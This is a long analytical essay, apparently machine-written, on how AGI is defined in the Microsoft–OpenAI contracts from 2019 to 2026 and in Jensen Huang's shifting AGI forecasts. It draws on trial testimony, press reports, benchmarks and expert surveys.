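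The trial record helps explain the figure. According to FindLaw's copy of the order, Microsoft could claim up to $20 billion on the $1 billion it invested in 2019, up to $12 billion on the $2 billion from 2021, and up to $60 billion on the $10 billion from 2023. These add up to $92 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reported the same total from an early 2023 planning document. The remaining $8 billion or so would presumably have gone to other early investors. The figure was much less than OpenAI needed to pay all its investors, a total that David Schizer, a tax law expert who testified for Musk, put at $275 billion, according to Luciano-Adams's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (2026).

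A test like this makes sense for an investor, because OpenAI cannot take its best technology away from Microsoft until it can pay what it has promised. But it is a strange definition of AGI. A program that only designed medicines could pass if the medicines sold well enough. OpenAI could also build a system able to do every job in the economy and still fail the test, if it gave the system away or if competitors with equally good systems forced prices down to cost.

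The reported wording was also ambiguous. OpenAI's systems needed only the *ability* to generate the profits, so OpenAI might have claimed success based on a forecast. It is unclear how many years of profit would have counted. If the AGI test followed what investors could claim, the required profit would also have risen every year. The $60 billion cap was due to rise by 20 percent a year from January 2025, so the first increase would bring it to $72 billion and Microsoft's total to $104 billion.

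However the companies calculated it, the threshold was very high for OpenAI in 2023. In notes from 2022, Mira Murati, an OpenAI executive, wrote that the goal people at the company mentioned most was $100 million in revenue. The AGI test required $100 billion in profit, a thousand times that amount.

It is also unclear how the test affected the board's power to declare AGI. Taken literally, "only when" means the board could not declare AGI before OpenAI's systems could earn the money. Yet Fortune (2025) wrote that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. Microsoft would have had little reason to worry if a $100 billion test had protected all its rights. Perhaps the test protected only some of them, or the board could judge for itself whether OpenAI's systems had the required ability.

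### Who could declare AGI, and what Microsoft could do about it

Microsoft had no seat on the board that could make this decision. The risk became clear in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman. Murati, by then OpenAI's chief technology officer, called Nadella and his technology chief, Kevin Scott, 10 to 15 minutes before Altman was told, according to GeekWire. The firing had nothing to do with a declaration of AGI, but it showed that the board was prepared to make a decision that mattered greatly to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, without consulting it.

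Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's staff, a move Nadella later said would have cost about $25 billion, and the board reinstated Altman within days. Nadella and his colleagues also commented on possible new directors. Nadella testified that he had objected to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he suggested, later joined the board. He also testified that the board could have ignored him, GeekWire reported. A board assembled with Microsoft's advice was perhaps less likely to surprise the company, but the directors still had to serve the non-profit's mission and had the power to declare AGI.

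If they had done so, Microsoft could have sued OpenAI for acting in bad faith, but the case might have taken years, as Windows Central pointed out. A judge or jury might have had to decide whether a system met the Charter's loose definition of AGI, and each side could easily have found experts to support its position. Unless the court ordered OpenAI to keep supplying its technology during the case, Microsoft might have had to sell outdated products.

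By April 2022, Nadella understood how much Microsoft depended on OpenAI. He wrote in an email that month that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had built its personal computers around software from Microsoft, which ended up with the more valuable business. Nadella testified that Microsoft was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP [intellectual property] development" to OpenAI, so he wanted Microsoft to have access to the results and build its own expertise.

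According to Piedmont Exedra (2026), Microsoft obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI, and later one for every ten OpenAI employees. This would have softened the effect of an AGI declaration, because Microsoft's engineers would have kept what they had learned even if OpenAI withdrew a licence.

OpenAI also had a lot to lose by declaring AGI. It ran its models on Microsoft's computers, and a declaration that most experts rejected would have damaged its credibility with its other funders. By 2025 it also badly wanted to change its corporate structure, which required Microsoft's permission.

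### The negotiations of 2025

OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a more conventional company, without caps on profit, that could eventually sell shares to the public. SoftBank had agreed to invest $40 billion, but half of that depended on the change. Microsoft could block the change because the 2019 agreement required approval for "major decisions" from investors who had contributed most of the money. GeekWire found that Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the conversion was one of these decisions.

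In June 2025 The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Microsoft was withholding its approval because it wanted the AGI clause removed. According to a news report that OODA Loop summarised, OpenAI executives, including Altman, thought they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella had doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark.

Both companies' views of AGI therefore matched their bargaining positions. The more likely a declaration of AGI seemed, the more Microsoft had to offer OpenAI to get rid of the clause. Both sides may still have been sincere. People who believe they are about to build AGI tend to join companies like OpenAI, and a software company with thousands of corporate customers has good reason to be more cautious.

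A confidential OpenAI research paper complicated the talks. "Five Levels of AGI" treated AGI as a matter of degree and was reportedly at the centre of the negotiations, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI–Microsoft Rift Centers on AGI Trigger Clause*. When news of OpenAI's five-level scale came out in July 2024, Fortune (2024) asked whether AGI was Level 4, at which AI helps to invent things, or perhaps a sixth level that OpenAI had not mentioned.

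A scale of this kind helps researchers describe gradual progress, but it is awkward for a contract under which Microsoft loses its rights all at once. If OpenAI had published a paper that put its best model at Level 3 of 5, and its board had then declared AGI, Microsoft's lawyers could have used the paper to argue that OpenAI's own researchers thought the model was two levels short. If the paper had instead associated AGI with a low level, OpenAI could have used it to defend an early declaration. Either company might reasonably have preferred that no such paper circulate, although TMCnet's account is secondhand and does not establish that the paper changed the final terms.

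The two companies signed a memorandum of understanding on 11 September 2025. Their joint statement (Microsoft, 2025) described the memorandum as non-binding and contained no information about AGI. The companies set a 45-day deadline to finish the contract and missed it by two days.

### The expert panel of October 2025

On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced the new terms. Microsoft would support the restructuring and hold about 27 percent of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The companies also divided Microsoft's rights into several parts, so that a verified declaration would end some of them and leave others alone:

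- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI, subject to safety guardrails.
- It could use OpenAI's research only until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- It had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology "until Artificial General Intelligence". Until then, Azure would also be the only cloud offering OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models.
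- It would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI.

"Research" here meant the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, along with models meant only for research or use inside the company. It did not cover other models' architecture, their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or the code for running them. If the panel had verified AGI in 2027, Microsoft could have kept using and selling a released AGI model for another five years, but it would have lost the right to see how OpenAI was building the next one.

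Under the agreement, Microsoft could also "now independently pursue AGI", alone or with other companies, which implies that earlier contracts had restricted it from doing so. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before AGI was declared, its models would have to stay below limits on computing power. OpenAI described these limits as far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time.

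The panel addressed one of Nadella's complaints from February 2025, when he had objected to companies "self-claiming" AGI, because OpenAI could no longer be the only judge of whether it had succeeded. But the public terms did not specify who the experts would be, who would choose them, what evidence they would examine, or whether the losing side could appeal. The panel's role was to verify a declaration by OpenAI, and nothing in the public terms allowed Microsoft or the panel to start the process if OpenAI built AGI without declaring it.

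OpenAI would have had little reason to keep quiet about reaching AGI, since a verified declaration would have freed it from sharing revenue and from Microsoft's exclusive rights. Microsoft would have wanted a demanding panel for the same reason, though it now had less to lose. It could lose income, exclusivity and access to research, but for the next seven years it could not lose the models it had built its products on.

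Reports from Musk's trial differ on when Microsoft gained rights to technology developed after AGI. Piedmont Exedra reported that the early agreements gave it no such rights and that the 2025 restructuring added them. Luciano-Adams reported that Musk's lawyer attributed them to the 2023 agreement. Piedmont Exedra's version is more plausible, because OpenAI described the rights as new in its October 2025 announcement, and Microsoft is unlikely to have spent mid-2025 fighting a clause that no longer threatened its access. The trial might have settled more of these details, but the judge limited what lawyers could ask Nadella about the restructuring because it took place after Musk sued.

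In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new investors and a partnership with Amazon, it and Microsoft issued a statement to reassure people that their own deal stood. They said that "the contractual definition of AGI" and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same (OpenAI, 2026), but they did not give the definition. It may no longer have been the $100 billion one in its reported form, which was based on the maximum profits investors could claim, because the restructuring had abolished that limit. If the companies had kept $100 billion as a fixed figure, the expert panel would have had to assess OpenAI's profits more than its AI.

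### Is the clause dead?

Two months later the companies changed the agreement again. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive, and OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same text on 27 April.

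On the same day, Willison and The Verge both concluded from the last phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in force. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* called the phrase only "an apparent reference" to the clause. None of the three had a statement from either company that it had deleted the clause.

Their conclusion is right about nearly everything that mattered commercially. AGI can no longer end Microsoft's exclusive rights, because Microsoft has none left, and it cannot end the revenue payments either. The licence to models and products had been safe since October. However, the announcement did not mention the expert panel, the limits on computing power or Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research. The research rights were to end when the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 at the latest. The companies may have removed that term, or they may have kept it and not thought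 it worth announcing.

Later evidence does not resolve this. The current version of OpenAI's *Our structure* no longer excludes AGI from Microsoft's licences, but it describes the structure of October 2025, so OpenAI may have made that change before the April amendment. In June 2026, OpenAI filed a confidential prospectus for a share sale, investingLive (2026) reported. Companies selling shares in the US normally have to disclose contracts this important, so any public version should show whether AGI still has any contractual effect.

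Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights in return for income that a declaration of AGI could not stop. OpenAI gained the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors and a cap on its payments to Microsoft. It pays Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, and The Information put the cap at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. At that rate, OpenAI would reach the cap after taking in $190 billion in revenue.

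### One declaration, four contracts

The practical effect of these changes is clearest in a hypothetical case where OpenAI's board declares AGI and Microsoft disagrees. The 2019 and 2023 terms in this table come partly from press reports and testimony, while the later ones come from the companies' announcements.

| Terms in force | Who decides | Microsoft's access to the AGI model | What else Microsoft loses |
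|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board, unless Microsoft wins in court | None | Possibly its rights to older models |
| 2023 | OpenAI's board, perhaps only once its systems can earn about $100 billion | None | Possibly its rights to older models |
| October 2025, reaffirmed February 2026 | An expert panel | Through 2032 | If the panel agrees: exclusive rights, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and access to research |
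| April 2026 | Unclear, but little depends on it | Through 2032 | Possibly access to research |

The last two rows refer to access to an AGI model that OpenAI releases or intends to release. A model meant only for internal use would count as research.

Suppose OpenAI earned $50 billion a year when the panel verified AGI. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft would have stopped earning a share worth $10 billion a year, though some payments from earlier years might still have been due. Under the April 2026 terms, it would keep receiving $10 billion a year until 2030 or until it reached the cap, so it would have almost no financial stake in the panel's verdict.

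### Did Nadella's scepticism serve Microsoft?

When Nadella spoke to Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025, Microsoft was roughly in the position described in the second row of the table. It had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and built its main AI products on OpenAI's models. It was also at least partly prevented from pursuing AGI itself. A few months later, it was reportedly using its veto to get rid of the clause. Nadella therefore had strong reason to tell the public that AGI was hype and that a company's own announcement of it would mean nothing. His phrase "self-claiming some AGI milestone" fairly described the power that OpenAI's board held over Microsoft.

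Nadella's later statements also fit this explanation. In November 2025, weeks after Microsoft gained the right to pursue AGI independently, he talked about the company's superintelligence team. He called himself "AGI-pilled" in November 2026, by which time an AGI declaration could no longer harm Microsoft much.

But some people at Microsoft doubted AGI before the contract existed, so their scepticism evidently did not depend on the clause. In early 2018, more than a year before the first investment, Microsoft executives were debating whether to keep giving OpenAI cheap computing power. According to emails that GeekWire examined, Harry Shum, who led the company's AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI the year before and "was not able to see any immediate breakthrough in AGI". Shum's view may not reflect Nadella's, and OpenAI was easier to doubt as a small laboratory in 2018 than as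 the maker of ChatGPT in 2025.

The dates also fit the contractual explanation imperfectly. The October 2025 agreement removed the worst danger for Microsoft by letting it keep OpenAI's models after AGI. If fear of losing them had been Nadella's main reason for scepticism, he could have softened his tone at once. Yet in his second interview with Patel that November, he still described AI as a tool and the technology as being in its early days. His tone changed noticeably only in June 2026. That was after the April amendment, which is consistent with the contractual explanation, but by then better models and Anthropic's success with programming tools had given him other reasons to change his mind.

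A remark on a podcast would also have done little to protect the contract, because the decision to declare AGI belonged to OpenAI's board, which had no obligation to consider Nadella's opinion. His remark might have made a declaration look less credible to the public, or helped Microsoft's lawyers a little in showing that the company had never accepted loose definitions. The veto, which Microsoft used, was far more powerful.

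Microsoft also stood to sell more computing power if customers believed that AGI was near. An executive who wanted only to maximise sales might have publicly praised OpenAI's progress towards AGI while arguing in private that OpenAI had not achieved it.

The timing therefore shows that Nadella had a motive, but not that the motive produced his opinion, because he would probably have had the same motive and said the same things if he had been sincere. The timing has even less bearing on whether he was right. His complaint that companies define AGI to suit themselves was a good one, and a contract that reportedly equated AGI with $100 billion in profits is among the best evidence for it.

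OpenAI's statements about AGI deserve the same scrutiny, because its executives reportedly felt close to declaring AGI when the threat of a declaration gave them leverage over Microsoft. In August 2025, during the negotiations, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term". The Decoder noted that the term still appeared to support deals worth billions of dollars.

### What a declaration would change now

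Altman reportedly expects OpenAI to have an AGI system running internally by the end of 2026. He and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also aim to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, they plan to "define what that means" when the time comes and have given up on finding a definition of AGI that satisfies everyone.

If OpenAI declared AGI this month, Microsoft would keep its licence and its payments. It might even profit, because it owns about 27 percent of OpenAI and investors who believed the declaration would presumably pay more for the shares. So Microsoft, which had good reason to fear a declaration in early 2025, may have more reason to welcome one by late 2026.

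The main exception is a system that OpenAI does not release. Under the October 2025 terms, models for internal use counted as research, and Microsoft would lose its rights to research once the panel verified AGI. The AGI system that Altman reportedly expects would be an internal model, at least at first. If the research term survived the April amendment, OpenAI could declare that an internal system was AGI, have the panel confirm it, and deny Microsoft access until it released the model as a product. Microsoft could still sell everything OpenAI had already released, but those systems would be less capable.

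## Jensen Huang's AGI forecasts and the definitions behind them

Until 2026, Microsoft stood to lose valuable rights if OpenAI declared AGI. Nvidia has more to gain from such a declaration because it sells chips to OpenAI and many of its rivals. Its founder, Jensen Huang, has made several such declarations. In 2023 and 2024, he predicted that AI would reach AGI within five years if AGI meant passing tests. In November 2025, he began saying that AGI was already here, while also calling the question academic.

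Huang defined AGI when he made his early forecasts, so anyone can check them. In his later declarations he used a much looser definition or none, which makes them poor evidence about what AI can do.

### The forecasts of 2023 and 2024

At the New York Times's DealBook Summit in November 2023, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked Huang whether he expected AGI within ten years. Huang said yes, depending on the definition, according to Business Insider India's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says artificial general intelligence will be achieved* (2023). If AGI meant software that could take "a whole bunch of tests" of basic intelligence and get results "fairly competitive to a normal human", he expected it within five years, as quoted in Hermiston Herald's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says AGI will be here in 5 years* (2023). That forecast runs to November 2028. He also said of the systems of the time,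 "We can't reason yet", and when asked when they would, he answered, "We'll see."

Sorkin also suggested a far more demanding standard, asking whether AGI would mean AI that could design the chips Nvidia was making. Huang agreed but gave no date for it. He added that AI had already helped Nvidia design the H100, the chip it was then shipping.

The following March, at an economics conference at Stanford University, Huang made the test-based standard harder. *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years* (Nellis, 2024) reports that he invited people to list every test they could imagine, and guessed that in five years AI would "do well on every single one". AI could already pass bar exams but still struggled with specialised medical exams, such as those in gastroenterology. Huang said AGI might be much further off by other definitions, because scientists disagree about how the human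 mind works and engineers need a defined goal. Stanford's account, SIEPR's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (2024), quotes him as saying that "you need to know what the definition of success is".

Later that month, at Nvidia's developer conference, he again defined AGI by a limited set of tests. Fudzilla reported that he thought software could do very well on a specified set of tests, "or maybe eight per cent better than most people", within five years. His examples were bar exams, logic puzzles, economics tests and pre-med exams, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says some form of artificial general intelligence*. AI was already passing bar exams, so part of his forecast had already come true.

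These three versions sound similar but can classify the same AI system differently. Suppose a system matches a typical person on 19 out of 20 tests and fails the last one badly. It would probably satisfy the November version, which required only competitive results overall, but it would fail the Stanford version, which covered every test. Whether it met the third version would depend on whether the list included the test it failed.

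### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

By November 2025 Huang had stopped forecasting when AGI would arrive. "We are already there," he said on a panel at a Financial Times event in London, which The Singju Post dates to 6 November. He added that "it doesn't matter" because the question was "a bit of an academic" one. The panel also included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. LeCun, then at Meta, told the audience that AGI would not be an event, because AI's abilities would grow gradually in different fields, according to PYMNTS's *AI Execs Say Tech Already Surpasses Humans in Some Ways*.

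In his best-known statement on AGI, Huang told Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2026, "I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman had asked whether it was five, 10, 15 or 20 years away, and Huang replied, "I think it's now." They were using what Fridman called a "ridiculous definition perhaps", under which AGI meant an AI that could do Huang's job by starting, growing and running a successful technology company worth more than $1 billion. The AI would have to innovate, find customers, sell to them, and manage a team of agents and people.

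Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang* shows Huang quickly weakening this claim. When Fridman asked whether an AI could run such a company, Huang said it was "possible". He pointed out that Fridman had said a billion but hadn't said the company must last. An agent might create a little app that a few billion people paid 50 cents to use, and the business might fail soon afterwards. He argued that many early websites were no more sophisticated than what an agent could now make. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

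Fridman had asked about an AI that could do the work of a chief executive, but Huang addressed only whether an AI could have one brief hit. That left out managing people and building something that lasts, which are most of the job. Huang also used the company's revenue instead of its valuation. Two billion customers paying 50 cents each would bring in $1 billion of revenue, but investors might pay very little for a business about to collapse.

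In August 2026, Ben Reitzes, a financial analyst at Melius Research, asked Huang how AGI and self-improving AI would affect demand for chips. Huang expected demand to rise further because companies would run huge numbers of agents around the clock. According to the transcript of Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), he said AI had arguably already achieved AGI "for many tasks", but called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". He thought it mattered more that AI was doing useful work, that companies were selling its output at a profit, and that more computing power would let them earn more.

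OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight days later, on 3 September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On 6 September, Huang wrote "AGI has arrived" on X, without his earlier hedge.

Huang was replying to Chase Lochmiller, the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre campus in Abilene, Texas. Lochmiller had called Abilene "the birthplace of AGI". Huang did not define AGI. He said that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were "coming online next", according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). An earlier post, which he deleted, had put the number of training chips at 300,000, according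 to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026).

### Are these statements consistent?

Huang's forecasts can all be true because they depend on different definitions of AGI. He could reasonably believe that AI would pass most exams within five years, would take much longer to design a chip on its own, and could already produce an occasional hit app. His podcast remarks are consistent for the same reason, although "we've achieved AGI" and "zero percent" came only two minutes apart.

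The declarations without definitions are harder to reconcile. If AI was "already there" in November 2025, AGI could not also arrive in September 2026 unless Huang had raised his standard in between. He may have meant in 2025 that AI could pass the tests he had described in 2023, and in 2026 that Astra could do something more, but he did not say so. He had also called AGI milestones senseless only 11 days before he celebrated one. He could consistently believe that a milestone is senseless and that somebody has passed it, but he would then have little reason to announce it. His post had more than 10 million views by the next morning.

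A forecast has to rule something out to be worth much. At DealBook, Huang said AGI would arrive within five years, depending on how you define it. That rules out almost nothing, because some definition will nearly always fit. He also said that by November 2028 AI would do about as well as a normal person on tests of basic intelligence. He deserves credit for that forecast because it could turn out to be false. By his own account, AI could not then do the multi-step reasoning that people are good at. Less than a year later, OpenAI released o1, a model built for reasoning, and the forecast now looks rather cautious.

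### Do AI systems in late 2026 meet his definitions?

The table gives a rough verdict on each definition as of December 2026.

| When | Huang's definition of AGI | When he expected it | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | About as good as a normal person on tests of basic intelligence | Within five years | Probably |
| November 2023 | Able to design Nvidia's chips | No date | No |
| March 2024, Stanford | Does well on every test anyone can imagine | Within five years | No |
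| March 2024, Nvidia conference | Does very well on a specified set of tests | Within five years | Yes, for the kinds of exam he listed |
| November 2025 | None given | Already | Impossible to say |
| March 2026 | Builds a billion-dollar business, even briefly | Already | Not yet shown |
| August 2026 | Does "many tasks" | Already | Yes, but so does much narrower software |
| September 2026 | None given | Already | Impossible to say |

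The best evidence on basic intelligence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark that François Chollet and his collaborators launched in March 2026. Earlier versions used fixed puzzles. In the new one, Kahn explains, an AI agent has to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out the goal, and keep learning as it goes. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that frontier models scored about 1 percent before Astra.

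Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's own harness, which gave it better memory. A harness is the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions. The model was the same both times, so the higher score reflects both the model and OpenAI's software. Testing them together is fair, since customers also use models through software, but the score would be less impressive if OpenAI had designed its harness mainly for this benchmark. ARC Prize said that it was not claiming AGI.

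Either score is far above 1 percent, so AI has probably met Huang's 2023 standard. It has not met his standard for chip design, because it is clearly helping people design chips but not doing the job for them. Nvidia told investors in August that AI tools were making its engineers more productive, and Huang had told Fridman that the company would employ more software engineers.

Under Huang's Stanford definition, a single failure is enough to show that AI has not reached AGI. The Center for AI Safety found such a failure when AI agents had trouble transcribing music. Huang's forecast could still come true, however, because his deadline is not until March 2029.

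Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build a billion-dollar company, but that this was "a hypothetical" until someone saw a person working alone with an AI model, or an agent by itself, do it. Even one success might not show much under Huang's loose definition. If people set a million agents to work launching apps and one app went viral, the definition would be met, even though each agent had only a one-in-a-million chance of success, which is lower than people expect of a good chief executive.

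In August 2025 Forrester, which sells research and advice to businesses, defined AGI as software that can pursue goals autonomously in different fields by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building software tools. It also divided AGI into stages, and it now says that Astra has reached the lowest, called "competent". Setting the criteria a year in advance was good practice, but a system at this stage only has to be effective in a specific domain under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with either "general" or "autonomous". Forrester itself describes Astra's collaboration skills as thin and notes that Astra loses what it learns in a session when the session ends.

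### How far a definition can move the date

Researchers' forecasts also depend heavily on wording. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues reported a survey of 2,778 AI researchers from late 2023, about the time of Huang's DealBook interview. Grace's team asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. Both questions were about when this would be possible, not when companies would replace people.

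The combined answers give a 50 percent chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent had to reconcile the answers. Perhaps "occupation" made respondents think of a whole person, with colleagues and responsibilities, while "task" suggested something small and self-contained.

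The dates also changed between surveys. A similar survey a year earlier had produced dates of 2060 and 2164, so full automation was now expected 13 years earlier on one wording and 48 years earlier on the other. The later survey is now useful mostly as history, because its respondents had seen none of the systems that AI companies have released since. But it still shows why a date for AGI means little without the exact question.

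In more recent work, researchers have tried to define AGI before measuring anything. *A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues, scores AI models on ten areas of thinking, each worth an equal share of the total. Only a score of 100 percent counts as a full match with a well-educated adult. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing new long-term memories, though a well-educated adult would be expected to manage both.

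Google DeepMind's 2026 proposal for measuring progress also has ten categories, but it reports them as a profile. According to Kahn, a system would have to match at least the median person in all ten to count as AGI. This difference matters because AI's abilities are very uneven. A model that got full marks in nine areas but could not remember anything from one day to the next could score 90 percent on Hendrycks's scale and seem nearly finished. It would not count as AGI under DeepMind's proposal, and it might not for years if memory turned out to be the hardest problem.

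When DeepMind's researchers published their standard, they could not yet fully apply it. Existing tests were weakest for five of the ten faculties, so the team offered $200,000 in prizes to outside researchers who could design better ones. Until good tests exist, neither Huang nor his critics can use this definition to settle whether AGI has arrived.

Two of DeepMind's founders, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, have also made forecasts using different standards. Legg's lower standard is that AI can do the mental tasks people can typically do, which he regards as the "natural minimum bar". In November 2026 he put the chance of this "minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

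Hassabis wants a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. This would protect well against leaked answers, because nobody had written the theory down by 1911, although removing every trace of later physics from the training data would be difficult. Almost every human would also fail this test. Yet the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported in October 2026 that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years.

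One founder thinks AI will more likely than not meet the minimum standard by the end of 2027, and the other expects it to meet a much stricter one by about 2029. The choice of definition changes these forecasts by a year or two, compared with 69 years in the survey. If progress is fast enough, a system may meet several definitions in quick succession, which would make it less important to settle which one is correct. That would give some support to Huang's view that the question is academic. But Legg and Hassabis work for the same company, which is trying to build AGI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent forecasts would be.

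Unlike Huang, neither of them says that AGI is already here. Legg gives odds on its arrival, which implies that he thinks it hasn't happened yet.

### Is Huang just selling chips?

TechSpot (2026) wrote that both times Huang declared AGI that year, he sounded as if he was just trying to sell more Nvidia chips. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* made the same criticism of the September post. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. In comments quoted by Forrester, he also complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and accused him of taking over a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

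Huang has a real incentive, because Astra advertises the chips that OpenAI trained it on and Nvidia is an investor in OpenAI. He also used the post to mention the next 400,000 chips. A chip supplier has less reason to dwell on the concerns that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, raised in an essay published the same day. Pachocki called for extreme caution and argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

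But extra excitement could not have sold many more chips in the short term, because Nvidia already could not make enough. In August it forecast revenue growth of about 70 percent in its next financial year, while Huang said demand was growing much faster. The company expected the shortage to last at least until the end of that year. A declaration of AGI might still help Nvidia charge higher prices or help OpenAI raise money for future orders, so there is still a commercial motive, but the benefit would come more slowly than the critics imply.

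If Huang was hoping to lift Nvidia's share price, he failed. The shares fell by 0.3 percent after the March podcast and by 2 percent on the first trading day after the September post. Shares in CoreWeave, a cloud company that does a lot of business with OpenAI, rose by 15 percent the same day, and Luria attributed that rise to Astra's quality.

However, share prices are a poor way to judge whether investors believe in AGI. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that AGI could make them fall. Faster growth should raise real (after-inflation) interest rates, and higher rates make a company's future profits worth less today. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates, so investors who expected something like Nadella's 10 percent growth should be demanding very high real rates. Real rates have risen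 by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra hardly affected them. Halperin also cited work by the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases.

This suggests that bond investors did not believe AGI had arrived in a form that would soon transform the economy. They may be wrong. Like Nadella's test, their bets depend on growth, and AGI could exist for some time before growth sped up.

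Huang's defenders could reasonably say that he was being a careful forecaster when he asked for a definition of AGI in 2023 and 2024. He specified tests and warned that AGI might be far away on other definitions, whereas a chip seller who only wanted headlines could have just promised AGI in five years. This defence does not work for September 2026, when he offered no definition. It only partly works for the podcast, where he accepted a definition that Fridman had made up on the spot, then loosened it until he could say yes.

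Huang's commercial interest cannot by itself explain why he became less careful, because Nvidia was selling AI chips throughout this period. Better AI systems are part of the explanation. In 2023 he was describing a future system, and a forecast makes sense only with a definition. By 2026 he could point to an impressive existing product, which made it easier to call something AGI.

His critics can shift the standard too. Marcus helped develop Hendrycks's definition, which is based on a well-educated adult, but in the argument over Astra he has relied on ten requirements from an earlier bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. According to Roytburg, they include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do. Others, such as laughing at the right moments in a film or mastering a new video game within hours, are much closer to ordinary human ability.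 Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts towards superintelligence. That criticism is fair at least for the screenplay, but Marcus did not write the list to exclude Astra, because it predates the model.

Marcus makes a stronger argument in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a paper with Quattrociocchi and Capraro that predates Astra. The paper argues that people who declare AGI are confusing high benchmark scores with the flexibility to cope with the real world. Halperin ran into this problem when he asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. One anecdote about an older model proves little about Astra, but a test-based definition such as Huang's can miss this kind of everyday failure.

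### How Huang differs from Nadella

Both Huang and Satya Nadella have said that AGI matters less than people think. In 2025 Nadella made AGI harder to claim by arguing that a company's announcement of it would mean nothing until the world economy grew much faster, which put any meaningful milestone years away. Huang has called AGI an academic question, but he has also made AGI easier to claim by saying that the industry has already answered that question.

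Each approach suited the speaker's company. Under Microsoft's contract, a declaration of AGI could hurt the company, while Nvidia's customers would need more chips if they believed that AI was already good enough to do valuable work. Huang's case for growth does not require AGI, though, because Nvidia will sell a great many chips if AI agents are useful and run all day. He told analysts that an agent uses perhaps 15 to 100 times as much computing power as a person using AI directly, and that Nvidia's roughly 40,000 employees might one day work alongside 400,000 agents, or even 4 million.

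Nadella and Huang agree more closely about work. Nadella distinguishes the knowledge worker from the knowledge work, much as Huang distinguishes the purpose of a job from its tasks. Huang's favourite example is radiology. He told Fridman that computer vision became better than people at studying scans around 2020, and that researchers had expected radiologists to disappear. Their numbers grew instead, because faster scanning let hospitals treat more patients, who needed more people to diagnose them. Huang expects the same for software engineers, because he hires them to solve problems and does not care how many lines of code they write.

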